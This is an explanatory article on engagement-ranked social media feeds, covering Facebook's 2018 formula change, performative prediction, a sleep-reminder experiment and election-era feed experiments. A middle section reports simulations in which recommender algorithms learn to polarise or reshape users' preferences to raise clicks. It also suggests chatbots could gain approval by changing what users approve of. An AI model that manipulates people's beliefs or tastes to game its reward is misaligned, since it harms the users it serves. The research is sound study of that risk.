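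The multipliers offered some protection. If only strangers were arguing about the cyclists, the complaint would score 300 and rank below the puppy. Among members of the same group, it would score 500 and still rank higher. The multipliers reflected Facebook's surveys, which had found that people cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. But someone who says that comments from friends are meaningful is probably not thinking of insults, and Jenna Burrell of the research organisation Data & Society pointed out to CNN that the note didn't mention asking people about the content of the posts or comments.

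Facebook's MSI formula was about interactions between friends, but it also affected newspapers and political parties, mainly through reshares. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2026), in *Ranking for engagement*, quote an internal document in which staff explain that MSI gave a newspaper's post no points when a user liked it. The post could earn points if the user was likely to reshare it and friends were then likely to comment on it or reshare it themselves, predicted activity that Facebook called "downstream MSI". Publishers who wanted an audience now had to post things that people would share and discuss with their friends.

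### The results and the warnings

By the company's own measures, the change largely worked. Hagey and Horwitz report that it slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. According to one memo, users found content from close connections more meaningful than content from distant acquaintances. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, although Metz describes a 2019 note that lists time spent looking at the feed among the figures that rose. The benefits varied by country. By April 2018 the new measure was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by the end of September Facebook had adopted a mixture of MSI and recommended video in 11 countries.

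In 2017, before the MSI launch, Facebook made emoji reactions worth five likes. According to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*, a staff member warned that this could produce a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content", and a colleague replied that it was "possible". The warning was about which posts the feed would select, since it could show more controversial posts even if nobody changed what they posted.

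In the summer of 2018, Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a senior Facebook official that the most divisive material was going viral. A BuzzFeed list of things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many of the commenters were criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had an interest in complaining, as its traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But if the new formula favoured divisive posts, a publisher could have profited by making more of them instead of complaining.

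Facebook's staff looked into the complaint, and in November 2018 a researcher reported in a memo that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they drew more negative comments. The same was true of 13 other popular publishers and sites. The researcher predicted that some publishers would "do the right thing" and that others would chase profit at the expense of their audience's well-being.

Outsiders could see part of the pattern by the following spring. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* (2019) cites figures from the tracking company NewsWhip showing that engagement in the first months of 2019 was 50% higher than in 2018, and that "angry" was the most common emoji reaction to political content. The article cautions that such content might have risen regardless of the algorithm.

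The best-known evidence that people adapt to a measure comes from an April 2019 report by two Facebook researchers who had heard from political parties in Europe. A Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative, and blamed the algorithm. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

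### Fixes adopted and refused

In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. Staff later focused on the downstream term. In early tests, reducing it for civic and health posts helped limit the spread of false content, and Facebook did this in the spring of 2020.

The staff responsible wanted to extend the change to all content, partly because the software that identified civic posts missed many of them in countries the company considered at risk. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, proposed this to Zuckerberg. According to her April 2020 memo, he was open to testing it but said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook had introduced MSI two years earlier to measure whether its feed was good for people, but protecting the number had become a reason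 to keep a feature that staff believed was spreading harmful posts.

Facebook also reduced the weight of the angry emoji in stages, reaching zero around October 2020. The sources give different dates for the first reduction. According to the proposal for the change to zero, which Metz quotes, staff had asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable". Facebook planned to stop counting deleted and single-character comments at the same time.

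These corrections would have made little difference to the two invented posts. The Week reports that "love" reactions ended up worth two likes. If comments and reshares kept their 30 points, the puppy's score would fall from 350 to 290 and the complaint's from 1,000 to 850. The complaint would still score almost three times as high, because most of its points come from people writing to each other.

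In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share political content. Other restrictions on news and politics followed. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) tracked more than five million posts from 40 American news organisations. Reactions to their posts fell by about 78% between 2021 and 2024, a far larger change than in 2018, while reactions to other pages, such as those of shops and sports leagues, rose. Restricting the whole subject hurt low-quality outlets most, but good ones also lost much of their audience. After Meta ended the policy in January 2025, reactions to news recovered, especially for the low-quality outlets.

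### What the documents can show about cause

Facebook's most quoted defence was "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* carried a spokesperson's statement that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before platforms like Facebook existed, and that meaningful engagement with friends and family was better for people's well-being than the alternative. Lars Backstrom, who oversaw the ranking of the feed, told the Wall Street Journal that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook employed a team to limit the damage. Zuckerberg argued that deliberately promoting anger would make no commercial sense, because advertisers don't want to appear beside it.

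The point about older divisions is fair, but it addresses a broader accusation than the one Facebook's staff made. They said the formula rewarded nastier posts, which could be true even if the formula had no effect on how divided any country was.

Internal documents are good evidence of what employees believed, when they believed it, what they proposed and who rejected it. Some also contain evidence about causes, such as the tests of the downstream term. But a memo recording that a party blamed the algorithm proves only that the party said so. The 80% figure was the party's own estimate, and politicians who have turned to attacks have a motive to blame someone else. Reporters also chose which passages of the leaked files to publish.

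An analysis of public posts by major Polish parties supports the claim that the rewards changed. The analytics firm Sotrender, which examined the posts for a Washington Post report carried by Stars and Stripes (2021), found that negative messages were more likely to get large numbers of shares after 2018, whereas previously a mixture of positive and negative posts had done well. The parties' own behaviour fits less well with the claim that they became more negative in response. Civic Platform, the main opposition party, appeared to have turned more negative in 2015, when it lost power, and the governing Law and Justice party became more positive on its main page after 2018. Facebook's report didn't name the party that gave the 80% figure, so it may have been neither of these. The analysis also left out unofficial accounts, where much of the political fighting took place.

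Poland's far-right Confederation party shows how Facebook's system can favour a group that already suits it, without the group changing its behaviour. The head of the party's social media team called the system a "hate algorithm" but had no complaints, because the party was already good at emotional messages. It had the largest Facebook following of any Polish party, although it held only 11 seats in parliament. Confederation formed in late 2018, after the change to the system, so there is no earlier record to compare.

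In Spain, insults and threats on public Facebook pages about politics rose by 43% over 15 months. But the period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in the autumn of 2017, before Facebook changed its formula, so the constitutional crisis could have caused the rise without the change.

If the parties believed that attacks would reach more people, they had a reason to attack, whether or not they were right about the algorithm. Facebook had tried three versions of MSI on a subset of users before the launch, but parties and publishers had little reason to change their posts for a fraction of their audience.

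### Studies from outside the company

One of the simplest studies comparing Facebook before and after the change, published in *Research & Politics* in 2022, looked at the pages of local American parties. According to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*, total shares of local Republican posts doubled relative to Democratic ones in the first half of 2019, even though Democrats posted more often. Meta called such an effect implausible, saying that the change had reduced public content in the feed and that the trends matched a divisive election cycle. The elections are a reasonable alternative explanation, since engagement rose during the midterm campaign in autumn 2018. But there was no similar rise on Twitter, where a national campaign should also have had an effect. Kevin Reuning, who co-wrote the study, said that nobody could establish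 the cause without access to the algorithm.

*Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues, 2024) used data from Meta to study how Americans engaged with 1,231 popular news sites from 2017 to 2020. Engagement fell until the end of 2017, then rose until early 2020. Soon after the rise began, the gap between the news that liberals and conservatives clicked on widened moderately, and low-quality sources gained ground. Both trends then gradually reversed, until a sharper deterioration in 2020.

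Fraxanet and colleagues suggest a mechanism that doesn't require publishers to change anything. For a given number of views, the most liberal and most conservative users left more comments and angry reactions than moderates. Giving extra weight to comments therefore increases these users' influence over what everyone sees. Reshares were spread more evenly across the political range. In 2020, Facebook apparently cut the weight of reshares but kept that of comments high, which might explain why the gap widened again. But the pandemic and a presidential election happened in the same year, and Fraxanet and colleagues don't claim to have established a cause.

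Germano and colleagues model this idea mathematically. Each click on an item adds 1 to its popularity, and a click followed by a share adds 1 + η, where η is the extra weight the platform gives to sharing. Suppose a moderate article and an extreme one each get 100 clicks, but 10 readers share the moderate article and 30 share the extreme one. If η is 0, they tie at 100. If η is 5, the extreme article leads by 250 to 150, so more people see it and click on it. They prove that, under their assumptions, raising η increases engagement, misinformation and polarisation together. The result depends on people with extreme views being more willing to share. If everyone is equally willing, as may be true of hotel reviews, extra weight on sharing can help accurate information spread.

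The same paper uses surveys to look for effects on political views. In Italy, the share of people describing themselves as something other than moderate, initially 36%, rose by about 5 percentage points more among those who used the internet to form political opinions than among those who didn't. In the United States, the share, initially 19%, rose by 4 to 7 points more among Facebook users than among users of other social media.

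These effects are large for a change to a formula, and the evidence for them has weaknesses. The Italian survey had no question about Facebook, so internet use served as a proxy for Facebook use. The difference became clear only from the third month after the change, around the time of a general election. Leaving out the months before the vote made the estimate larger, which suggests that the campaign wasn't the cause, but the election's aftermath could still have been. The American surveys took place at irregular intervals, so it is hard to tell whether the two groups were already diverging before the change. Experiments that randomly assign people to different feeds are a better test of the effect on political attitudes.

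In the working paper *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement*, Shaw (2025) uses Meta's data to study the multipliers that favoured close connections. Shaw measures the tendency of articles shared by one political group to reach like-minded users rather than others, and estimates that it roughly doubled when the formula changed. Shaw also estimates that each 1% increase in this tendency widened the engagement advantage of unreliable outlets over reliable ones by 0.41%. Facebook introduced an update to favour trusted sources at the same time, which complicates the comparison, although that update should have worked against unreliable outlets.

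Ordinary users seem to have adapted too. Among people who had already seen an article, the tendency to share news from their own side rather than the other rose by 0.46% for each 1% increase in like-minded exposure. Shaw attributes this to people sharing partisan material more readily when they expect their audience to approve. The estimates compare the months before and after January 2018, so other changes in American politics at that time could account for part of the effect.

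## When the system learns from the behaviour it causes

When publishers write posts to suit a ranking formula, those posts and the comments they draw become data for the next version of the system. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs change people's behaviour and the system then learns from that behaviour. A designer who assumes the data shows what people would have done without the system will misjudge both the people and the system.

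*Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes the feedback loop in recommender systems. Users' choices supply the training data, the trained system makes suggestions, the suggestions influence users' next choices, and the company retrains the system on those choices. One of the paper's examples is a simulation of predictive policing. Each day a program sends officers to the district with the highest predicted crime, the officers report the crimes they discover there, and the reports go back into the program.

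Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, and officers would find ten crimes a week in whichever one they patrolled. Old records list 51 crimes in the north and 50 in the south, so the program sends the patrol north. After ten weeks, the records list 151 crimes in the north and still 50 in the south. Every entry is true, but someone reading the records could conclude that the north has three times as much crime. The published simulation also ended with a distribution of crime that looked unrealistic compared with the historical data. The researchers corrected the program by making it less likely to send officers back to a district as reports of discovered crimes came in.

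More accurate predictions don't necessarily stop a recommender from narrowing users' interests. Pedreschi and colleagues cite theoretical work in which interests narrowed quickly under a recommender with perfect accuracy. A larger pool of items and some randomness in users' choices slowed the narrowing.

### Stable models and best models

Before Merton, Oskar Morgenstern had argued in 1928 that reliable economic forecasting was impossible because forecasts alter events. Three economists replied in the 1950s that a forecaster could allow for people's reactions. Suppose that predicting a 40% vote for a candidate produces 44%, and predicting 60% produces 56%. If the result changes with the forecast without sudden jumps, some forecast between 40% and 60% must come true even after it is published.

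Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought this idea into machine learning. A bank's prediction of default is performative, for example, because the bank may charge a higher interest rate when it predicts a high risk, which makes default more likely. The paper defines two properties that a model may have in such a setting:

- A model is performatively stable if it fits the data that arise from its own use better than any other model would. Retraining on those data returns the same model.
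- A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data that its own use would produce.

The two can differ, as a version of the paper's coin-flipping example shows. Suppose that some viewers would click on a certain kind of video 70% of the time if the system predicted an even chance. A higher prediction gives the video a better place on the screen, and every 4 points of it add 1 point to the click rate:

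click rate = 70% + ¼ × (prediction − 50%)

A team that starts by predicting 70% will see a click rate of 75%. It retrains the model to predict 75%, sees 76.25%, and soon settles at about 76.7%, where the prediction matches the click rate. In the table, the error is the average squared gap between the prediction and the outcome, which is 1 for a click and 0 for no click.

| Prediction | Resulting click rate | Error |
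|---|---|---|
| 70% (first attempt) | 75% | 0.190 |
| 76.7% (stable) | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| 90% (lowest error) | 80% | 0.170 |

The 90% prediction is too high, but it has the lowest error because it pushes viewers towards clicking, and nearly certain behaviour is easier to predict. Retraining would not lead the team to it. If they launched it, they would see a click rate of 80% and lower the prediction. At 76.7%, they could not tell from the data that a model with a lower error existed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a review also called *Performative Prediction*, compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason. They distinguish learning, or fitting people's current behaviour better, from steering, or moving people towards behaviour that suits the model. "Optimal" refers only to the model's error, and viewers may be no better off with the optimal model than with the stable one.

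Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a single stable model if people's behaviour responds weakly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. Each round of retraining then reduces the distance to the stable model by at least a fixed proportion. In the example, each round removes three quarters of the remaining distance. A weak response also keeps the stable model close to the optimal one.

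If people respond strongly to a system's predictions, retraining may never settle on a stable model. For example, a navigation app might predict that a road will be clear, so drivers fill it. After retraining, the app predicts a jam, drivers avoid the road, and the next version predicts that it will be clear again.

The theory also covers people who change their behaviour to get a better score, such as loan applicants who rearrange their finances to look creditworthy. But *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) cautions against equating the theory with Goodhart's law. The borrower who defaults because of a high interest rate wasn't trying to influence the bank's model.

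### The sleep-reminder experiment

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms, with more than 400 million daily users, ran a campaign to encourage users to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly clips, mostly under thirty seconds long, telling viewers that it was late. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised these clips' ranking scores for a random 10% of registered users. The increase ended once a clip had appeared in a user's feed, so it directly changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos that an average user receives in a day.

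*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, by Shilei Luo, Song Yao and Dennis Zhang, compares 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the group with the bonus, and total use was 2.18% higher. Late-night use was still 6.9% higher in the week after the campaign and 3.6% higher in the eighth week. Total use stayed 0.8% to 1% higher for six weeks, after which the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

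Only 18.5% of the group with the bonus received a clip, compared with 2.3% of the others. The paper therefore also estimates the effect on people who received a clip because of the bonus, and finds a 93% rise in late-night use. That percentage is relative to the average for all users, about a third of whom never opened the app at those hours during the campaign. The rise was probably smaller relative to what the recipients usually watched at night.

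Some people may have responded as planned. Among users who had not opened the app late at night in the week before the campaign, late-night use was about 2% lower in the group with the bonus, although this difference could easily be due to chance.

The rise was very probably unintended, even though the company earns more when people watch more and also saw the campaign as an opportunity to experiment. Telling people to go to sleep would be an unlikely way to try to keep them awake. The planners seem to have thought of the clips as a message to viewers, but the clips also produced new data about those viewers.

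### How the clips could have changed the feed

Luo and colleagues think the platform had been showing some people less celebrity content than they would have liked. This can last because people who rarely see a type of video give the system little evidence that they enjoy it. If the recommendations are hard to change, or the system responds only to strong evidence, ordinary use may never produce enough evidence to change them. The researchers call this range of weak evidence an "inaction zone".

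Suppose that celebrity videos would ideally make up 30% of the feed for a group of viewers, but the system's estimate is 10%. New evidence moves the estimate part of the way towards the truth:

new estimate = old estimate + weight × (true taste − old estimate)

More informative evidence gets more weight. Suppose also that the system changes the feed only when its estimate moves by more than 5 percentage points.

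| | Weight | New estimate | Movement | Celebrity share of the feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 0.1 | 12% | 2 points | stays at 10% |
| Campaign week | 0.5 | 20% | 10 points | rises to 20% |

When the campaign ends, the bonus disappears but the feed stays at 20%. The formula follows the paper's model, but the figures are invented. The threshold is a simplified stand-in for retraining costs and other obstacles to change, and Luo and colleagues didn't observe it in the platform's software.

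### Other explanations for the rise

In the eight weeks after the campaign, the feed changed in many of the 38 categories of video that the platform tracks. The share of recommendations was 3.9% higher for games than in the comparison group, 2.5% higher for anime and 1.3% higher for sports, but 2.4% lower for books and 1.8% lower for cars. The categories that gained most tended to be those that had appeared alongside celebrity videos in people's feeds before the campaign. If the clips had raised viewing only because they were new or because they persuaded people that staying up was fun, the effect should have faded soon after the campaign, and novelty should mostly have increased viewing of the clips themselves.

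Another possibility is that the clips acted as advertisements for celebrity content, since advertising can have lasting effects and increase interest in related products. To test this, Luo and colleagues measured the proportion of recommendations that people watched separately from what the system recommended. That proportion rose slightly in almost every category, but not clearly more in categories close to celebrity content, where advertising should have worked best. They attribute the rise to the system also becoming better at choosing individual videos within each category.

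Friendly messages from celebrities might also have made people fonder of the platform as a whole. But time spent watching live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't select, did not change. This counts against the idea but, according to the paper, doesn't fully rule it out.

Some of the evidence for the learning explanation is weak. If that explanation is right, the feed should change most for people who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the system's predictions about them were the least certain. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are too small to distinguish from chance. The share of celebrity videos was only 0.6% higher after the campaign, far less than the rise for games, which is odd if the system had learned that people liked celebrity videos. The platform also uses the time of day to score videos, so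 people who stay up later may receive a different mix for that reason alone.

Because assignment was random, the rise in use is much more certain than the explanation for it. If anything, the measured rise may be an underestimate, because both groups shared a recommender, and what it learned from one group could have changed the other's feed.

The effect on users' welfare is unclear. If the learning explanation is right, people received videos that suited them better, and some of the extra viewing may have been worthwhile. But the increase was largest at the hours when the campaign was urging people to sleep. Finding better videos may have helped a night-shift worker on a break but harmed a student with an exam in the morning. The rise in the proportion of recommendations watched doesn't show that users benefited, because videos that are harder to resist would also have raised it. The platform's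 data record what people watched, but not how they slept or whether they were glad they had stayed up. Luo and colleagues leave the question open and suggest adding surveys to future experiments.

### Whether a recommender can gain by changing its users

In the learning explanation, the recommender discovers tastes that viewers already have. A more worrying possibility is that it could do better by giving them new ones. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a system judged on how well it predicts clicks can improve in two ways. It can make better predictions, or it can change its users so that they are easier to predict, either by altering their interests or by driving away the unpredictable ones. Nobody at the company needs to want this. The argument has four premises:

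- What people see affects what they later want or believe, or whether they keep using the service.
- Some tastes produce more engagement than others, perhaps because there is more content to satisfy them or because strong tastes lead to more clicks than mild ones.
- The training process gives a recommendation credit for its later effects as well as for the immediate click.
- The algorithm has enough data and capacity to find the recommendations that have those effects.

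The third premise depends on how engineers build the system. Many recommenders are built to maximise only the next reaction. Others use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over a series of actions. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) reports growing interest in this approach, with notable work at YouTube and Meta.

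In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated a recommender that makes 30 recommendations to each user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing news source each time. They programmed left-wing and right-wing users to react to articles from the opposing side by becoming more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a maximum probability of 75%.

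The algorithm learned a strategy with three stages. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked. In the second quarter it mainly showed them right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on. For the rest of the session it showed them left-wing articles, which they clicked on more often than before. It used the same strategy with right-wing users, but with left-wing and right-wing articles swapped. Centrists had no such reaction to exploit, so it showed them the articles they already preferred.

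This strategy increases clicks only if people react strongly enough. Suppose a user clicks on 40% of articles from their own side and 10% of those from the other. Thirty articles from their own side would bring 12 clicks on average. If each opposing article raises the 40% by 5 percentage points, showing seven opposing articles followed by 23 from the user's own side would bring about 18 clicks. If each raises it by only 1 point, every opposing article lowers the total, and showing none would bring the most clicks.

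Even in the simulation, a simple rule with no strategy of polarising people earned a similar reward to the algorithm's. The rule chose sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most successful one. Yet the algorithm learned the polarising strategy each time the researchers retrained it. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that their simulation shows an algorithm can learn such a strategy, but provides much less evidence about what would happen on a real platform.

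### Why short-sighted algorithms may not be safe

Rewarding an algorithm only for immediate clicks seems like a simple way to keep it from changing users over time, because later clicks would not add to its reward. Krueger and colleagues tested this idea with a game in which a program either cooperates or defects in each round. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round but raises it by a full point in the next. A program that maximises only its current-round score should always defect, and programs trained in the ordinary way almost always did.

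The researchers then tried population-based training, which runs several programs side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the programs often cooperated. One likely reason is that programs that had cooperated earlier had higher scores when the copies were made. A company that tests several versions of its feed for weeks and keeps the most successful is also selecting on delayed results, so it could favour versions that change their users, even if each version is optimised only for the next click.

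Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service. Population-based training made the service's predictions accurate sooner, and readers' interests changed faster and further. Some change was inevitable because the researchers had programmed readers to become more interested in whatever topic appeared at the top of the page. The training method increased this change, but only in programs that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly. The researchers proposed repeatedly moving each program between separate copies of the environment so that it couldn't benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the game but not in the news simulation.

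A recommender can change users' tastes even when it gains nothing by doing so. Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose preferences shifted with what they saw. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning drew users with varied tastes towards the same point, and a short-sighted recommender did the same, but less strongly. Under random recommendations, tastes stayed more varied and drifted in the opposite direction.

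Carroll and colleagues propose that companies use past records to estimate how a new recommender would change people's preferences before launching it, and penalise it when those changes differ from ones they consider safe. One option is to treat the changes that would happen under random recommendations as safe. In their simulation, recommenders trained with such a penalty caused smaller unwanted shifts and still produced engagement. The hard part is deciding which changes are safe. People don't normally encounter content at random, and the penalty could count against a recommender that helped someone discover jazz. The researchers accept that their method will penalise some harmless systems.

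### Evidence from real platforms

Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice. One obstacle is that researchers rarely have the right data. According to Pedreschi and colleagues, studies usually record what people chose but not what the system had recommended beforehand or how often the company retrained it. In *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (2024), Dean, Dong and colleagues found that mathematical research on recommenders had mostly tried to anticipate and control their effects on society, and had focused less on monitoring those effects. They add that standard designs implicitly treat people's preferences as fixed. A company that uses such a design would have no direct estimate of how much its system was changing those preferences.

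Evidence from real platforms supports the first premise, that exposure affects later behaviour. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people who were paid to use their apps less kept using them less after the payments stopped. Exposure to X's ranked feed has led to lasting changes in whom people follow. But these findings don't show that an algorithm has learned to change people because doing so raises its reward. Chatbots that learn to please could similarly gain approval by changing what their users approve of.

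The sleep-reminder experiment also can't show whether the system changed viewers' tastes or only learned more about them. The paper's model treats tastes as fixed while the system's estimate of them improves. But people who receive more gaming videos for eight weeks may come to like games, and the figures for recommendations and viewing could look much the same in either case. Showing both groups the same random selection of videos after the campaign could help separate the two explanations. If the group with the bonus watched more of the gaming videos, their tastes had probably changed. If both groups made the same choices, the system had probably just learned more about its viewers.

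## Whether engagement-ranked feeds change political attitudes

Popular accounts often assume that ranked feeds have made people more extreme or more hostile to their political opponents. The claim has three premises:

1. Ranking gives extra prominence to hostile or extreme posts.
2. As a result, people see more of these posts than they would choose to.
3. Seeing them changes people's political attitudes.

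Evidence for the first two does not establish the third, since people can read an angry post and keep the opinions they already had.

Researchers who test the third premise usually measure affective polarisation, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and about the other one. They ask people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm). A person who gives their own party 80 and the other 25 has a gap of 55. Party loyalty and opinions on issues are separate measures, and a feed could change one of the three without changing the others.

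### The YouTube rabbit hole

In the late 2010s, the best-known version of the claim was about YouTube. The "rabbit hole" thesis, which the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci popularised in a 2018 newspaper article, was that the site's recommendations led viewers from mainstream videos to increasingly extreme ones. This was plausible because a system that maximises watch time could learn to do this if extreme videos kept people watching longer.

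It is hard to tell whether a viewer whose videos become more extreme is following the recommendations or looking for such videos. In 2024 Hosseinmardi and colleagues tried to separate the two with bots, automated accounts that showed what the recommender would have offered if a viewer had behaved differently. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) cites this among several studies of YouTube and Google's search engine that found little evidence of "filter bubbles", in which people see only views like their own. In 2025 Liu and colleagues reported that slanted recommendations had limited effects on polarisation in experiments with an imitation of YouTube.

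These studies count against the idea that YouTube's algorithm routinely radicalises ordinary viewers. They are weaker evidence about its effects on a small number of susceptible people, or over years of viewing. YouTube announced in January 2019 that it would recommend fewer borderline videos, so later data cannot show how its recommendations affected viewers before then.

Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) review the behavioural research in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* and list three common misperceptions: that the average person sees a lot of harmful content, that algorithms are largely responsible, and that social media is a primary cause of problems such as polarisation.

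### What ranking adds to a feed

The first premise is well supported on some platforms. In an audit of Twitter, Milli and colleagues found that the algorithm selected angrier and more partisan tweets than a chronological feed did. But outside researchers do not control a company's algorithm and may not know when it changes.

A team led by William Brady avoided this problem by writing its own algorithms for Bluesky, a social network whose open design allows custom feeds (Northwestern University, 2026). According to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), the team randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 American election. One ranked posts by engagement, one was chronological, and one reduced the influence of the accounts that engagement ranking usually favours, regardless of what they posted. After the election, people with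 the engagement-ranked feed saw 57.3% more political posts than people with the chronological feed. They also saw more posts that were moral, emotional or about their own group.

Hardly anyone in the experiment reacted to such posts. Small groups of very active users produced most of the extreme content and most of the reactions to it, and the algorithm used their reactions to select posts for everyone. This supports the second premise, as does the finding that people enjoyed Bluesky more with the feed that reduced those accounts' influence.

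Engagement ranking also changed what participants believed about other people. They overestimated how much members of their network disliked the other political side, but underestimated how acceptable the network found toxic language, perhaps because they had seen so many people object to it. Such beliefs may affect behaviour. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four studies on a simulated platform with 7,295 participants. People who saw too many moral and emotional political posts thought these were more common than they were, which made them more inclined to post some themselves. However, people can believe that their friends hate the other party without hating it themselves.

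### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 presidential election, Meta worked with outside academics on experiments with consenting users. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons, and the lead academics had the final say over what they wrote. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) quotes Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed as its independent observer and who called the studies rigorous but thought Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

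*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment mentioned earlier, in which people with a chronological feed spent less time on both platforms. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December. On Facebook, people with the chronological feed saw almost 50% less uncivil content than people with the ranked feed, which fits the first premise. But the share of content from untrustworthy sources was more than two-thirds higher. Facebook's ranking apparently promoted rudeness while holding back misinformation.

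On Facebook, people's choice of friends, groups and Pages had more influence than ranking on how much they saw from their own political side. Like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of the ranked feed and 48.1% of the chronological one, so most of that content would have been there without the algorithm.

Despite these changes, Guess and colleagues detected no significant effect on affective polarisation, polarisation over issues, knowledge of the news or political participation.

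Other experiments in the project each removed or reduced one suspected cause. One hid reshared posts, which cut the share of untrustworthy news from 6.2% to 2.5%. Another reduced content from like-minded sources by about a third. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports an experiment that removed political advertisements for six weeks. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) describes one that cut content from sources that repeatedly published misinformation by about 70%. None of these experiments detected an effect on polarisation or other political attitudes.

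Iyer lists several possible reasons. Three months may be too short, and persuasion is difficult in the middle of a presidential campaign. Politics is also a small part of what most people see on Facebook, where posts linking to political news made up 3.9% of what American adults saw. And people with a chronological feed still had friends with ranked feeds, who could pass on what the algorithm had shown them.

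### The dispute over Facebook's emergency measures

An experiment on ranking compares a new feed with the usual one, but Facebook's usual feed changed while the 2020 experiments were running. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election, some of them to make untrustworthy news less visible. Using a separate Meta dataset, they estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in the period when the changes could have had an effect.

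Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and a rough calculation shows how much the emergency measures could have contributed to that difference. If such content made up 10% of the chronological feed, it made up 5.9% of the ranked feed. If the measures reduced that share by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been 7.8% without them, and the ranked feed would have had only 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. The true effect of the measures was probably smaller, because the decline began only after election day, when the experiment was almost half over. The estimate is also uncertain because Bagchi and colleagues defined untrustworthy sources differently.

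The researchers may not have taken the changes fully into account. According to Courthouse News, Wagner said that Facebook had announced them publicly but that the team had not discussed them widely. Meta said it had been open about them.

The criticism weakens any claim that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from misinformation, but it is a weaker objection to the finding about attitudes. If the emergency measures had hidden a political effect by removing untrustworthy content, removing much more of it should have produced a visible effect, and the experiment that cut such content by 70% found none. However, Meta has not published the exact effects of most of the 63 changes, and some may have altered the feed in other ways.

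### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The 2020 experiments took ranking away from people who were used to it. Gauthier and colleagues also tested the effect of adding ranking, using X. In summer 2023, they randomly assigned American users to X's ranked "For you" feed or its chronological "Following" feed and paid them to stay on the assigned feed for about seven weeks. The main results cover 4,965 people.

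Of these, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed. Comparing those who moved to the ranked feed with those who stayed gives the effect of switching the algorithm on. The other 3,759 had been using the ranked feed, and the same comparison among them gives the effect of switching it off. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
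|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had an unfavourable view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |

All three effects of switching on were statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching off were. The second result is unlikely to be due to a small sample, because the switching-off group was three times as large. Neither change affected partisanship or affective polarisation.

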